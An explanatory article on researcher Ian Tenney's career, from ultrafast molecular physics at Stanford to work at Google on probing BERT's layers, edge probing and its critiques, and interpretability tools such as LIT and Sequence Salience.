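# Ian Tenney: career and research on what language models represent

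## From molecular physics to language research at Google, up to 2018

Ian Tenney is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and works on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally and why they produce the outputs they do. Tenney mostly studies language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict words from large amounts of text. Tenney is known for a 2019 paper on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and for co-creating the Learning Interpretability Tool, a program for examining a model's behavior. According to Tenney's personal homepage, Tenney is a staff research scientist on the People + AI Research (PAIR) team and was previously a physicist.

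### Ultrafast physics at Stanford

In 2012 Stanford University's physics department gave Tenney the David S. Levine Award. According to Stanford Physics' *Student Awards*, it goes each year to the most outstanding physics student in the junior class, judged on academic breadth and ability in experimental physics. Tenney's online publication list reflects that breadth, as its earliest entry, also from 2012, is a chemistry paper on polymers derived from glycerol.

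The physics papers came from Philip Bucksbaum's laboratory at Stanford and the neighboring SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory. The lab studied "ultrafast" motion, which is how atoms and electrons in a molecule move over a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Because no camera is fast enough to record this, experimenters fire two pulses of light at the molecule. The first starts the motion, and the second, after a precisely controlled delay, measures the state the molecule has reached. Repeating this with many different delays produces a sequence of snapshots.

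In *Ultrafast X-ray Auger probing of photoexcited molecular dynamics* (2014), Tenney and 30 co-authors applied the idea to thymine, one of the four bases of DNA. An ultraviolet pulse excited the molecule, and an X-ray pulse then knocked out an electron from deep inside an atom. When another electron fills such a gap, the energy released can eject a third, called an Auger electron, whose own energy depends on the molecule's condition at that instant. The energies of Auger electrons from oxygen first rose as one carbon–oxygen bond stretched, then fell within 200 femtoseconds as the molecule relaxed. According to *How DNA protects itself from UV light* (2015), a summary from the US Department of Energy, this relaxation lets the ultraviolet energy leave as heat before it can damage the DNA. The main part of the experiment ran on SLAC's X-ray laser, according to the department's *Molecular Sunscreen*.

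Tenney was the second of 39 authors on *Ultrafast isomerization initiated by X-ray core ionization* (2015), a study of acetylene, a molecule of two carbon atoms with a hydrogen at each end. One X-ray pulse removed an inner electron from a carbon atom. A second pulse removed enough more electrons to blow the molecule apart, and the team used the momentum of the fragments to work out where the atoms had been. The resulting "molecular movie" showed the hydrogen nuclei moving substantially within 12 femtoseconds.

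That interpretation needed revision after Li, Inhester and colleagues (2017) simulated the molecule's behavior in *Ultrafast isomerization in acetylene dication after carbon K-shell ionization*. Their simulation reproduced the main features of the measurements without any isomerization, meaning lasting rearrangement of the atoms, in the first 100 femtoseconds. They warned against reading molecular structure too directly from fragment momenta. Li's co-authors included Bucksbaum and the 2015 paper's first author, Chelsea Liekhus-Schmaltz, but not Tenney.

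The one physics paper with Tenney as first author concerns a slower process, the rotation of whole molecules. Molecules in a gas tumble in every direction, which makes it hard to measure any property that depends on which way they point. A laser pulse much shorter than one rotation can line them up by giving each molecule a twist. Shortly afterwards, many of them point the same way before they fall out of step. But quantum mechanics permits only certain rotational energies, and in a straight molecule such as nitrogen these roughly follow the formula E = B·J(J+1), where J is a whole number that counts units of rotation and B is a constant for the molecule. Because the energies follow this regular pattern, the alignment returns at fixed intervals, much as runners on a circular track bunch up repeatedly if their speeds are all multiples of one speed. Physicists call each return a revival.

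Most molecules are not straight. Sulfur dioxide is bent and resists rotation differently about each of its three axes, which makes it an "asymmetric top". Its rotational energies are irregular, so the rotating molecules never quite come back into step. Earlier work on revivals in such molecules had mostly used cold, thin beams of gas, where collisions hardly matter. For *Collisional decoherence and rotational quasirevivals in asymmetric-top molecules*, Tenney, Artamonov and colleagues (2016) instead sealed the gas in a glass cell at room temperature and about half of atmospheric pressure, where collisions are frequent. An infrared pulse set the molecules rotating, and a weaker violet pulse followed at delays that increased in steps of 50 femtoseconds. An aligned gas changes the polarization of light passing through it, so the team used the polarization of the second pulse to measure the alignment.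 They then fitted the whole curve of alignment against delay with a nine-parameter model built on a quantum simulation of the molecule.

They could follow the alignment for 27 picoseconds (a picosecond is a thousand femtoseconds) and distinguish two ways of losing it. Some collisions change how fast a molecule rotates, while others disrupt only the timing of its rotation. In sulfur dioxide, the timing disruptions reduced the alignment more than twice as fast as the changes in speed, at 104 per nanosecond against 39. Earlier experiments on nitrogen and carbon dioxide had found that speed-changing collisions dominated. Tenney and colleagues attributed the difference to sulfur dioxide's permanent electric dipole, an uneven distribution of charge through which a rotating molecule can disturb its neighbors from a distance. They had not isolated that cause, and proposed doing so by diluting the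 gas with a noble gas. They also found that stronger alignment lasted longer. The correlation was very high (0.97), but it was based on four datasets from a single sample of gas.

After the fit, an unexplained bump remained at 9.2 picoseconds. The team identified it as nitric oxide, which their laser had been accidentally making from the small amount of air in the cell.

### The move to Google

The sources do not give precise dates for this part of Tenney's career. Tenney's homepage lists no degrees and does not say when the job at Google began. An award Tenney received as a junior in 2012 suggests a bachelor's degree in about 2013, assuming the usual four-year course. The 2016 paper, published that January, gives a Stanford address for Tenney and acknowledges support from the National Science Foundation. It is weak evidence of when Tenney left physics, because its references include molecular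 data that the team looked up in July 2014, so some of the work was well under way a year and a half before publication. The first firm date for Tenney at Google is 2018, when a paper with 16 authors listed Tenney at Google AI Language, the company's language research group.

Tenney has also taught a course on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information. The homepage mentions the course without a number or years, so he could have taught it before or after the move.

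### Wikipedia edits and the study of representations

Natural language processing was changing quickly when Tenney's first language papers appeared. A neural network processes its input in successive steps, called layers, and at each layer a language model computes a list of numbers, called a representation, for every word or passage. Older systems gave a word the same numbers wherever it occurred, but in newer ones, such as ELMo, released early in 2018, the numbers depend on the rest of the sentence. The word "bank" therefore gets different numbers when it refers to a river than when it refers to a lender. Systems built on the newer representations did better on almost every language task, but nobody can tell what the numbers mean by looking at them.

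Researchers can test what information a model's representations contain by training a probe. They keep the model fixed and train a small classifier to predict some property of a word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb, from the representation alone. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, they conclude that the representation contains information about that property.

Tenney's first language paper, *WikiAtomicEdits* (Faruqui, Pavlick and colleagues, 2018), introduced a dataset of 43 million "atomic" edits in eight languages, taken from Wikipedia's edit history. An edit is atomic if a person inserted one unbroken phrase into an existing sentence or deleted one from it. An example would be changing "The bridge opened in 1932" to "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932". Unlike ordinary text, each edit records a human judgment about what a sentence lacked or could do without. The team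 found that the language people write while editing differs from that in standard text collections, and that models trained on edits pick up different aspects of meaning and discourse than models trained on raw text do.

Two of the co-authors, Ellie Pavlick and Dipanjan Das, were important to Tenney's later work. Pavlick held posts at both Brown University and Google AI Language in 2018, and is the most frequent collaborator on Tenney's author page in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in the field. Das was an NLP researcher at Google.

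### The 2018 workshop at Johns Hopkins

In the summer of 2018, Johns Hopkins University hosted JSALT, a six-week research workshop where teams from different institutions work together on one problem. Its Sentence Representation Learning Team set out to improve how neural networks represent the meaning of whole sentences. The team planned to build one shared encoder, which turns a sentence into representations, and attach a small separate model for each task. It chose Cookie Monster as its mascot, partly because it was studying ELMo.

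The main result was a comparison of ways to pretrain such an encoder, or train it on one task so that other tasks can reuse it. Language modeling was a popular choice, but research groups had used different models, data and tests, so nobody knew how much of the success came from the task itself. *Looking for ELMo's Friends* (Bowman, Pavlick and colleagues, 2018) compared 17 pretraining tasks using the same encoder design. The tasks included translation, predicting replies on Reddit, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained a new model on top of it for each of the nine tasks in GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Including baselines and combinations of tasks, they tested 40 encoders and trained 360 models on top of them. They also repeated most of the comparison with the full ELMo model supplying the input.

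| Pretraining of the shared encoder | Average GLUE score | With ELMo as input |
|---|---|---|
| None (random numbers) | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| English–German translation | 68.1 | 72.1 |
| Generating the next sentence | 68.7 | 71.7 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 69.1 | 72.1 |
| Language modeling, larger dataset | 70.4 | not run |
| All tasks from outside GLUE together | 69.9 | 72.4 |

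Language modeling was the best single pretraining task, and the best combination of tasks set a record for frozen encoders. An untrained encoder with random weights came within about two points of language modeling, partly because a direct connection let the task models bypass the encoder and see the original word representations. Across five runs with different random starts, the untrained encoder's scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so language modeling's lead is probably real. Most of the other tasks did little or no better than no pretraining.

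The averages also hid large differences between tasks. For the untrained encoder, adding ELMo raised the score on a test of grammatical acceptability from 16.9 to 38.5, but did not improve the score on a test of whether two sentences mean similar things. Across all the encoders, a good score on one task was often a poor predictor of the score on another. Bowman and colleagues concluded that pretraining an encoder and then freezing it might not be a sound basis for further work. Results from a rival approach, fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model for each new task, supported this conclusion. A fine-tuned model from OpenAI had already reached 72.8 on GLUE's held-out test data, against 69.7 for the workshop's best. The workshop's study took more than 100 days of computing on a single graphics processor, and the team lacked the resources to tune the settings for each task, so a poor score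 may be weak evidence of what a pretraining task could achieve with more care.

The published version, *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (Wang, Hula and colleagues, 2019), covered 19 tasks and added BERT, which had come out after the workshop. Training BERT further on an intermediate task often made it worse at the final one. Many of the same people, including Tenney, also studied a narrower skill, the understanding of small grammatical words such as prepositions and "wh-" words (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2019). A different pretraining task did best on average in that study, one in which the model assigns every word a detailed grammatical category, though language modeling also did well. Which pretraining worked best therefore depended a good deal on what the researchers tested.

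Freezing a model may be a poor way to get the highest score, but a probe depends on it, because otherwise the model could learn the answer during the test. But if a classifier can do well on top of a random encoder, which has learned nothing, a high score alone is weak evidence of what the model learned in training and needs to be compared with a baseline.

The team released its code under the name jiant. When Pruksachatkun, Yeres and colleagues, including Tenney, described the software in a paper (2020), it covered more than 50 English language-understanding tasks. Researchers could use a configuration file to choose models and tasks for both probing and pretraining experiments, and the developers checked that the software reproduced published results for BERT and its successor RoBERTa. The workshop collaboration also produced edge probing, the method that Tenney, Das and Pavlick soon applied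 to BERT.

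## Probing BERT with Ellie Pavlick and Dipanjan Das, 2018–2022

### Edge probing

Edge probing tests whether a model's representations of a few words contain information about the role those words play in the whole sentence. The name comes from drawing a sentence's structure as a graph, in which labeled lines, or edges, connect spans of words. Tenney, Xia and colleagues introduced the method in *What do you learn from context?* (2019), presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Tenney was the first of 11 authors, and Das and Pavlick were the last two.

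Suppose the probe must identify the role of "the old bridge" in the sentence "The storm damaged the old bridge". The researchers run the sentence through a frozen model and give the probe the positions of two spans, "damaged" and "the old bridge". The probe uses learned weights to combine the representations of the words in each span into a single list of numbers. It then joins the two lists and feeds them to a small neural network, which outputs a probability for each possible label. The correct label here is the one for the thing acted on.

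The probe has no access to words outside the two spans. If the label depends on the storm, the probe can succeed only if the model has put information about the storm into its representations of the words in the spans. The probe's task is also easier than that of a working language system, which must find the spans before labeling them, because the researchers supply the spans.

Tenney and colleagues converted eight standard language tasks to this format and probed four models: ELMo, BERT, OpenAI's GPT, and CoVe, a model trained on English–German translation. For each model they also trained a baseline probe on representations of individual words, with no information from the rest of the sentence. The difference between a model's score and its baseline score measures what context adds. The table gives F1 scores for ELMo and BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT. F1 combines the share of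 the probe's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | What the probe decides | ELMo: words alone → in context | BERT-large: words alone → in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on | 90.4 → 96.7 | 88.1 → 96.9 |
| Constituents | What kind of phrase a span is | 69.1 → 84.6 | 69.0 → 87.0 |
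| Dependencies | How two words relate grammatically | 80.4 → 93.9 | 80.2 → 95.4 |
| Named entities | Whether a name belongs to a person, a place and so on | 92.0 → 95.6 | 91.8 → 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | 74.1 → 90.1 | 76.5 → 92.3 |
| Proto-roles (first of two datasets) | Properties of a participant, such as awareness of the event | 80.1 → 84.8 | 79.6 → 85.8 |
| Relations | How two things relate, such as cause and effect | 55.7 → 77.8 | 56.2 → 82.4 |
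| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 75.3 → 84.0 | 75.7 → 91.4 |
| Coreference, hard pronouns | The same, where grammar alone cannot settle it | 54.3 → 53.5 | 53.0 → 61.4 |

For ELMo, context added about 15 points on constituents and 14 on dependencies, which are both syntactic tasks. It added about 5 on proto-roles, which depend more on meaning, and nothing on the hard pronouns. Similarly, within semantic roles, ELMo gained 19.0 points on core roles such as the doer of an action, which follow the grammar closely, but only 8.8 on others such as purpose or cause. Relations were an exception. They gained 22 points, but many of them are easy to guess from a keyword such as "caused", and the baseline probe recovered more than 70% of that gain when the researchers gave it the words in the sentence. The researchers concluded that these representations encode syntax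 more than higher-level meaning.

The conclusion fits ELMo better than it fits BERT. BERT-large gained 15.7 points from context on ordinary coreference, slightly more than the 15.2 it gained on dependencies. Raw gains are hard to compare across tasks because some baselines leave little room for improvement. ELMo's modest gain on parts of speech, for example, removed about two-thirds of the baseline's errors.

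Random encoders had done surprisingly well at the Johns Hopkins workshop, so the team also tested a copy of ELMo with random weights above the word level. It beat the baseline, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of full ELMo's improvement. In another comparison, the team gave the baseline probe access to a word's immediate neighbors. One neighbor on each side closed 72% of the gap to full ELMo, and two closed 79%. Much of what ELMo adds is therefore local, but it also adds long-distance information. The probe's score on full ELMo fell by only 7 points as the distance between two grammatically linked words grew from adjacent to eight words apart, while the scores with random weights or with neighbors alone fell rapidly.

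For BERT and GPT, the probe scored 1 to 3 points higher on average when it could mix all the layers than when it had only the top layer and the original word representations, so the most useful information seemed to be in the middle layers.

### The pipeline paper

Traditional language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labeled each word's part of speech, another used those labels to work out the grammar, and later programs identified names, then semantic roles, then which expressions referred to the same thing. BERT's designers did not assign these stages to its layers, but in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) investigated whether the stages appear there anyway. They used edge probing to locate each task in two ways.

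One measure, the center of gravity, shows which layers a probe relies on when it can use them all. The probe receives a weighted average of the layers and learns the weights during training. If s(ℓ) is the weight on layer ℓ, and the weights add up to 1, the center of gravity is Σ ℓ·s(ℓ), the weighted average of the layer numbers. A probe with half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 8 would have a center of gravity of 6.

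A probe may put a large weight on a layer without needing it, because an earlier layer might have served almost as well. The other measure, the expected layer, deals with this by adding layers one at a time. The researchers train one probe on layer 0, which holds the word representations before any context, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. If Δ(ℓ) is the score gained by adding layer ℓ, the expected layer is

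Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ).

Suppose the scores are 60, 80, 90 and 92 as the top layer goes from 0 to 3. The gains are 20, 10 and 2, which add up to 32. Multiplying each gain by its layer number gives 1×20 + 2×10 + 3×2 = 46, so the expected layer is 46/32, or about 1.4. The score is highest at layer 3, but most of the improvement comes by layer 1.

The tasks followed roughly the traditional order: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles, coreference. In BERT-large, the expected layer rose from between 3 and 4 for parts of speech to between 9 and 10 for coreference. The centers of gravity were closer together, all between about 12 and 16. The team also found that the probes' weights were concentrated on a few layers for syntactic tasks but spread across much of the network for semantic tasks.

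This order is an average over many sentences, and single sentences can depart from it. One example in the paper begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" is slang for "beat". Probes on the early layers labeled "toronto" as a place. Between layers 3 and 7 the label changed to an organization, which is correct because the word refers to a team. By layer 2 or 3, the probe for semantic roles had already identified "toronto" as the thing smoked, so information about the word's role was available before the correct entity label, the reverse of the usual order. Tenney and colleagues took such cases as evidence that BERT can use higher-level information to revise low-level decisions.

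In another sentence, where "china today" is the name of a broadcaster, the corrections did follow the order of the pipeline. The probes first labeled "today" as an ordinary noun and a date. The part-of-speech label changed to a proper noun in layers 3 to 5, the entity label changed to an organization in layers 4 and 5, and the name became a candidate for the doer of the action only in layers 6 to 9.

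### What a probe's score can show

A probe learns from labeled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of showing what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk a few months after the pipeline paper. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "bridge" might always be labeled a verb. Grammatical information doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

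On ELMo's first layer, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy but also scored 92.8% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 4.5. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. Edge probing uses the first, more flexible type of classifier. Hewitt and Liang made that type less flexible by cutting the hidden layer to 10 units, which raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed accuracy.

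The layer order is based on each task's expected layer, which depends on differences between probes of the same design. The probes' general ability to memorize should therefore largely cancel out, but only if words are equally easy to recognize at every layer. In ELMo they were not. Probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so which layer represents parts of speech better depends on the measure. Hewitt and Liang did not run the test on BERT.

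In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs baselines but objected to using the control task as one. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. They argued that the ideal solution is therefore pure memorization, which makes the task nothing like language. Researchers have kept using control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability from November 2026, still presents them as the baseline for judging a probe.

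Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, avoided the problem by examining the words BERT itself predicts for a gap at each layer, without using a probe. They found the same broad division of linguistic knowledge between layers, so it is unlikely that the probes created the pattern. They also found that which layers hold syntactic and semantic information depends on the kind of word, which a single average per task cannot show.

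Another worry is that researchers choose the categories. A probe trained to label nouns, verbs and organizations can only find those categories, even if the model divides up language differently. In *Asking without Telling* (2020), Julian Michael, Jan Botha and Tenney developed latent subclass learning to address this. They trained a classifier on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a span is a named entity, but forced it to sort the positive cases into unlabeled groups as part of answering. They then compared the groups with the categories linguists use.

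BERT and ELMo produced stable groups, some of which matched familiar categories, such as names of people. Others divided the examples differently from the standard labels, for instance by separating large numbers from small ones. The study is good evidence that the representations contain some linguistic categories that were not supplied as labels. It does not address the order of the layers or show whether BERT uses the categories.

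A representation can contain information that doesn't affect what the model does. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this on BERT. They identified the parts of a representation that a linear classifier used to predict a property such as part of speech, removed them until the classifier could no longer predict it, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. How well a probe could predict a property did not correlate with how much removing it worsened BERT's word predictions. This is a serious problem for any claim that BERT works through a pipeline, because the 2019 measures show where information becomes readable, not whether later layers depend on it. The "toronto" example has the same weakness. The labels changed in a suggestive order, but nobody removed the information about the word's role to see whether the entity label would still have changed.

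Pavlick and Tenney also examined the question of use with Amil Merchant and Elahe Rahimtoroghi in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020). They compared BERT before and after further training on particular tasks, using probes, a measure of similarity between representations, and experiments that disabled parts of the model. Fine-tuning mostly changed the top layers and did not wipe out linguistic information, but the extent of the change depended on the task. Training BERT to parse sentences changed most of the network, while training it to answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another changed much less. The 2019 findings, which came from frozen models, are therefore also relevant to the fine-tuned models that people deployed. However, some linguistic information may have survived fine-tuning because the new task did not involve it.

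### Whether the order is stable

The pipeline paper probed the versions of BERT that Google had released, with only one training run for each size. Another run, with different random starting weights and the training data in a different order, might produce a model whose layers are organized differently.

The first evidence from other models came from *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), which reports a similar order in BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and in a multilingual BERT. It describes the English order as named entities before dependency parsing, whereas Tenney's conference poster puts parsing before entities. "Parsing" covers both constituents and dependencies, so the two descriptions may be compatible, but the middle of the sequence is less distinct than its ends. The 2020 paper also finds useful information spread unevenly over many layers and advises against relying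 on any single one.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the 2019 evidence and concluded that it did not establish a pipeline-like separation between layers. Using their own probe, which also took account of a word's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed, they found stronger regularities than those tied to layer depth. They agreed that BERT's structure has a linguistic basis but thought layer depth explained it poorly.

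Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, looked at how much new information each layer adds to the one before it. They used pairs of tasks with an obvious expected order. One pair separated words used as their usual part of speech from words used as a rarer one, which should require more context and so emerge later. They tested seven BERT models, each in a different language.

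The layer with the largest gain over the word representations, the usual measure, averaged 3.6 for common tags and 6.1 for rare ones, which is the expected order. The order reversed for the layer that added the most new information, which averaged 2.3 for common tags and 1.3 for rare ones. For both kinds of tag, about three-quarters of the total gain came in the first three of 12 layers. A second pair of tasks, finding the word that governs a given word and finding the word that governs that governing word, kept the expected order on some measures, but results differed between individual models.

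The expected layer also counts gains, so this criticism applies more to the center of gravity and to studies that report only the best layer. The criticism helps explain why BERT-large's expected layers were so much lower than its centers of gravity, because a probe with access to every layer may use information that an early layer supplied and later layers only passed along. The different results from Kunz and Kuhlmann's models are harder to interpret, because language, training text and training run all varied together.

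Tenney, Das and Pavlick were co-authors of MultiBERTs, which Thibault Sellam, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2022. The team trained the 12-layer version of BERT 25 times with the same recipe, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and released all 25 models. They also published a statistical method for judging whether a finding would hold for new runs of the recipe or is specific to one model. Their main worked example concerned gender bias in coreference. The project made it possible to test properly whether the layer order is stable, but did not settle the question.

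### Newer models

BERT is small and old by current standards, and most later language models learn to predict the next word from the text before it. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (ACL, July 2026), Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. In an October 2025 version, *Echoes of BERT*, they used eight tasks to test directly whether the order found in 2019 persisted, and found that it did. Syntax came in the early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations later.

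The published version has a narrower subject, and its results complicate the idea of a pipeline. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that information about inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, is readable at every layer, while information about which word it is weakens with depth. A low expected layer for a grammatical task therefore shows where the information first becomes easy to read, but the information may remain available in all later layers. In the study, the gap between readable and usable information also appeared in some newer models, where probes could read inflection accurately from the middle layers even though changing the representations there had a reduced effect on the output.

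The order found in 2019 still holds as a rough average. In several languages, and in models several years newer than BERT, grammar tends to become readable at an earlier layer than coreference. The evidence that BERT works as a pipeline, with each stage depending on the one before, is much weaker. Even the newest model in Li and Subramani's study, from 2024, is far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

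## Building interpretability tools with the People + AI Research team, 2020–2024

From 2020, Tenney also worked with Google's PAIR team to build software for investigating a model's specific mistakes. If a model classifies a negative film review as positive, for example, an engineer may want to know which words caused the error and whether the model will repeat it elsewhere. Probing gives researchers more general facts about a model, such as which layers hold grammatical information.

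Wattenberg and Viégas announced the People + AI Research group (PAIR) in July 2017 to study the "human side" of AI (*PAIR*, 2017). They had in mind the engineers and researchers who build AI systems, professionals such as doctors and farmers who might use them at work, and the general public. PAIR would release free tools as well as papers. It began with two programs, both called Facets, that display the data engineers use to train models. Wattenberg and Viégas argued that machine learning requires people to debug their data as well as their code.

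It is unclear when Tenney joined PAIR. Wexler and Tenney (2020) introduced the tool to the public that November in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, as joint work by PAIR and Google's language team. Tenney was then a software engineer at Google Research and may still have belonged to the language team. Papers from early 2024 still list Tenney's affiliation as Google Research, while Tenney's homepage places PAIR within Google DeepMind.

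### The Language Interpretability Tool

LIT runs in a web browser and lets people examine a model's behavior on single examples and across a whole dataset. PAIR already had the What-If Tool for experimenting with simpler models, but researchers had invented many ways to analyze language models, often with separate software for each. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) wrote in *The Language Interpretability Tool* that switching tools or adapting a method from research code could take days. They wanted users to be able to notice a pattern, guess its cause and test the guess in one place.

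The user supplies a model, a dataset and a short Python script that connects them to LIT. The script must include a "spec" for the model and another for the dataset, each listing the fields and their types. Suppose the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The dataset's spec lists two texts and a label from a fixed set. The model's spec lists the same two texts as input and a set of probabilities as output, with a note that these are predictions of the label.

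The script starts a server that holds the models, the datasets and the analysis components. Some components explain a prediction, some generate new examples from old ones, and others calculate scores such as accuracy. They use the specs to determine how to handle an unfamiliar model. The accuracy component, for example, looks for a field of probabilities, finds the label that the probabilities refer to, and compares the two. The server also stores the models' predictions, so users don't have to wait for a large model to compute them again.

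The browser page shows panels that suit the model. These can include a searchable table of examples, an editor for changing them, a table of scores and a three-dimensional plot of the model's representations. The panels are linked, so a user who selects a cluster of points in the plot sees the model's scores on those examples. Users can also compare two models, or one model's behavior on two examples, side by side.

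This flexibility had drawbacks. Methods that manipulate a model's internals needed extra code because LIT worked with any model that could run from Python. The original version could also handle only about 10,000 examples at once.

### Checking a film-review classifier

In one of the 2020 case studies, Tenney and colleagues tested how well a version of BERT that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative handled negation. They searched the table for sentences containing "not" and found 56. The model had classified all of them correctly, which surprised them, and they looked for signs that the result was less reliable than it seemed.

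They chose the negative sentence "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" and asked for a salience map, which colors each word by a score for how much it affected the output. The map highlighted "not" and "ultimate". They then tested both words with counterfactuals, which are inputs changed in a controlled way to see whether the output changes. Deleting "not" made the model's prediction strongly positive. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive, a reasonable reading of "It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie".

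The edits are better evidence than the map because they show what the model does when the words change. But Tenney and colleagues report edits to only one sentence, and only to the highlighted words. Without edits to the other words, the example can't show whether the two highlighted words mattered most.

The same approach can start from a known error. In one demonstration, Wexler and Tenney used a salience map on a misclassified review and identified "laughable" as a word that seemed to be wrongly raising the score.

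Another case study looked for the source of an error in the training data. T5, a Google text-generation model, had summarized a news story about the cricketer Alastair Cook with the phrase "by former captain" where a name should have been. Using LIT, the team retrieved the 25 training examples whose representations were most similar to the model's at that point. "Captain" appeared 34 times in them and "former" 16 times, which suggested that the model had learned a strong tendency to produce the phrase. But an example can resemble an error without having caused it, a problem Tenney took up in his later research on training data.

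### Gendered correlations

The team also used LIT to examine a coreference model on sentences that mention two people, such as a technician and a customer, and then use a pronoun for one of them. They selected occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model got male pronouns right 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time.

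In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), Webster, Wang and colleagues, including Tenney and Pavlick, developed a set of measurements for problems of this kind. For coreference, they measured how readily a model linked "she" to each profession and correlated the result with the share of women in that profession. A model that did not rely on the stereotype would have a correlation near zero. Two sizes of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, had the same accuracy on ordinary coreference (0.92) but correlations of 0.28 and 0.50.

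Researchers using that test must decide in advance which stereotype to look for. The team therefore added another test, in which the model fills in the blank in sentences such as "Maria studied [BLANK] at college". A statistical test then identifies answers that depend on whether the name is typically male or female. Art and music were consistently among these answers.

The researchers then tried two ways of reducing the correlations in BERT-large. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the coreference correlation from 0.37 to 0.10 but also lowered accuracy from 0.93 to 0.88. Adding copies of training sentences, with the gendered words changed, lowered the correlation only to 0.25 but preserved nearly all the accuracy. Neither method helped on the one test that used real text, in which the model predicts people's professions from online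 biographies. The measure of gendered errors on that test stayed at 0.29 with dropout and was 0.32 with the altered sentences.

### How practitioners take up interpretability tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues pointed out that little research had evaluated whether interpretability tools help the people who build models. In *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), Narges Ashtari, Tenney and four colleagues studied how model builders find and adopt new interpretability methods in production work. Their participants were 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. In a follow-up, the researchers showed early design ideas to seven practitioners.

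The participants had varied tasks but ran into nearly identical obstacles, none of which a better salience map would remove. One was turning a worry about a model into a question they could answer with an interpretability method. Others came from having to involve other people in investigating a model, and from the lack of standard practices across teams with different functions.

The researchers described even self-reported experts as "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular teaching about the methods during their normal work, and recommended such support for everyone, whatever their experience. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues give experience more weight in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which sets out a framework for how experts and novices differ and recommends designs that support both the reasoning typical of experts and the exploration typical of novices.

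### Debugging prompts with Sequence Salience

By 2024 many developers were writing prompts for a general-purpose model instead of training a separate model for each task. The prompts often included instructions and several worked examples, and when an answer was wrong, developers had to guess which part of the prompt was responsible. That February, Google featured a new version of LIT as the debugging tool for Gemma, its family of open models. It included Sequence Salience, which Tenney, Mullins and colleagues described in detail two months later in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024).

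The user selects part of the model's answer, and the tool scores all the text before it. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begin by turning each token into a list of numbers. The tool feeds the prompt and the answer back through the model and calculates a loss, L, which is larger the less probable the model found the selected tokens:

L = −Σ log p(t),

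where the sum covers each selected token t, and p(t) is the probability the model gave it. The tool then calculates the gradient of L for every earlier token. If x is a token's list of numbers, its gradient g is a list of the same length that describes how fast L would change if each number in x changed slightly.

The tool can turn this into one score per token in two ways. GradNorm takes the length of the gradient, √(g₁² + g₂² + …), so a token scores highly if small changes to it would affect the loss a lot. Grad·Input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in x and adds the results, to estimate roughly how much the token changes the loss compared with setting its numbers to zero. If x were (2, 1) and g were (3, −4), GradNorm would give 5 and Grad·Input would give 6 − 4 = 2. Real models use much longer lists. Tenney and colleagues chose these methods partly for speed,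 because each needs only one run of the model per explanation.

Scores for hundreds of word fragments are hard to read, so the tool adds them up by word, sentence, line or paragraph, or by units that the user defines. Long passages can score highly just because they contain more tokens, since GradNorm scores are never negative and an extra token can't lower the total. The team thought this was not a major problem, because in informal use short segments such as punctuation did not score highly and the important segments were easy to spot. However, a bias toward long segments would also produce low scores for punctuation.

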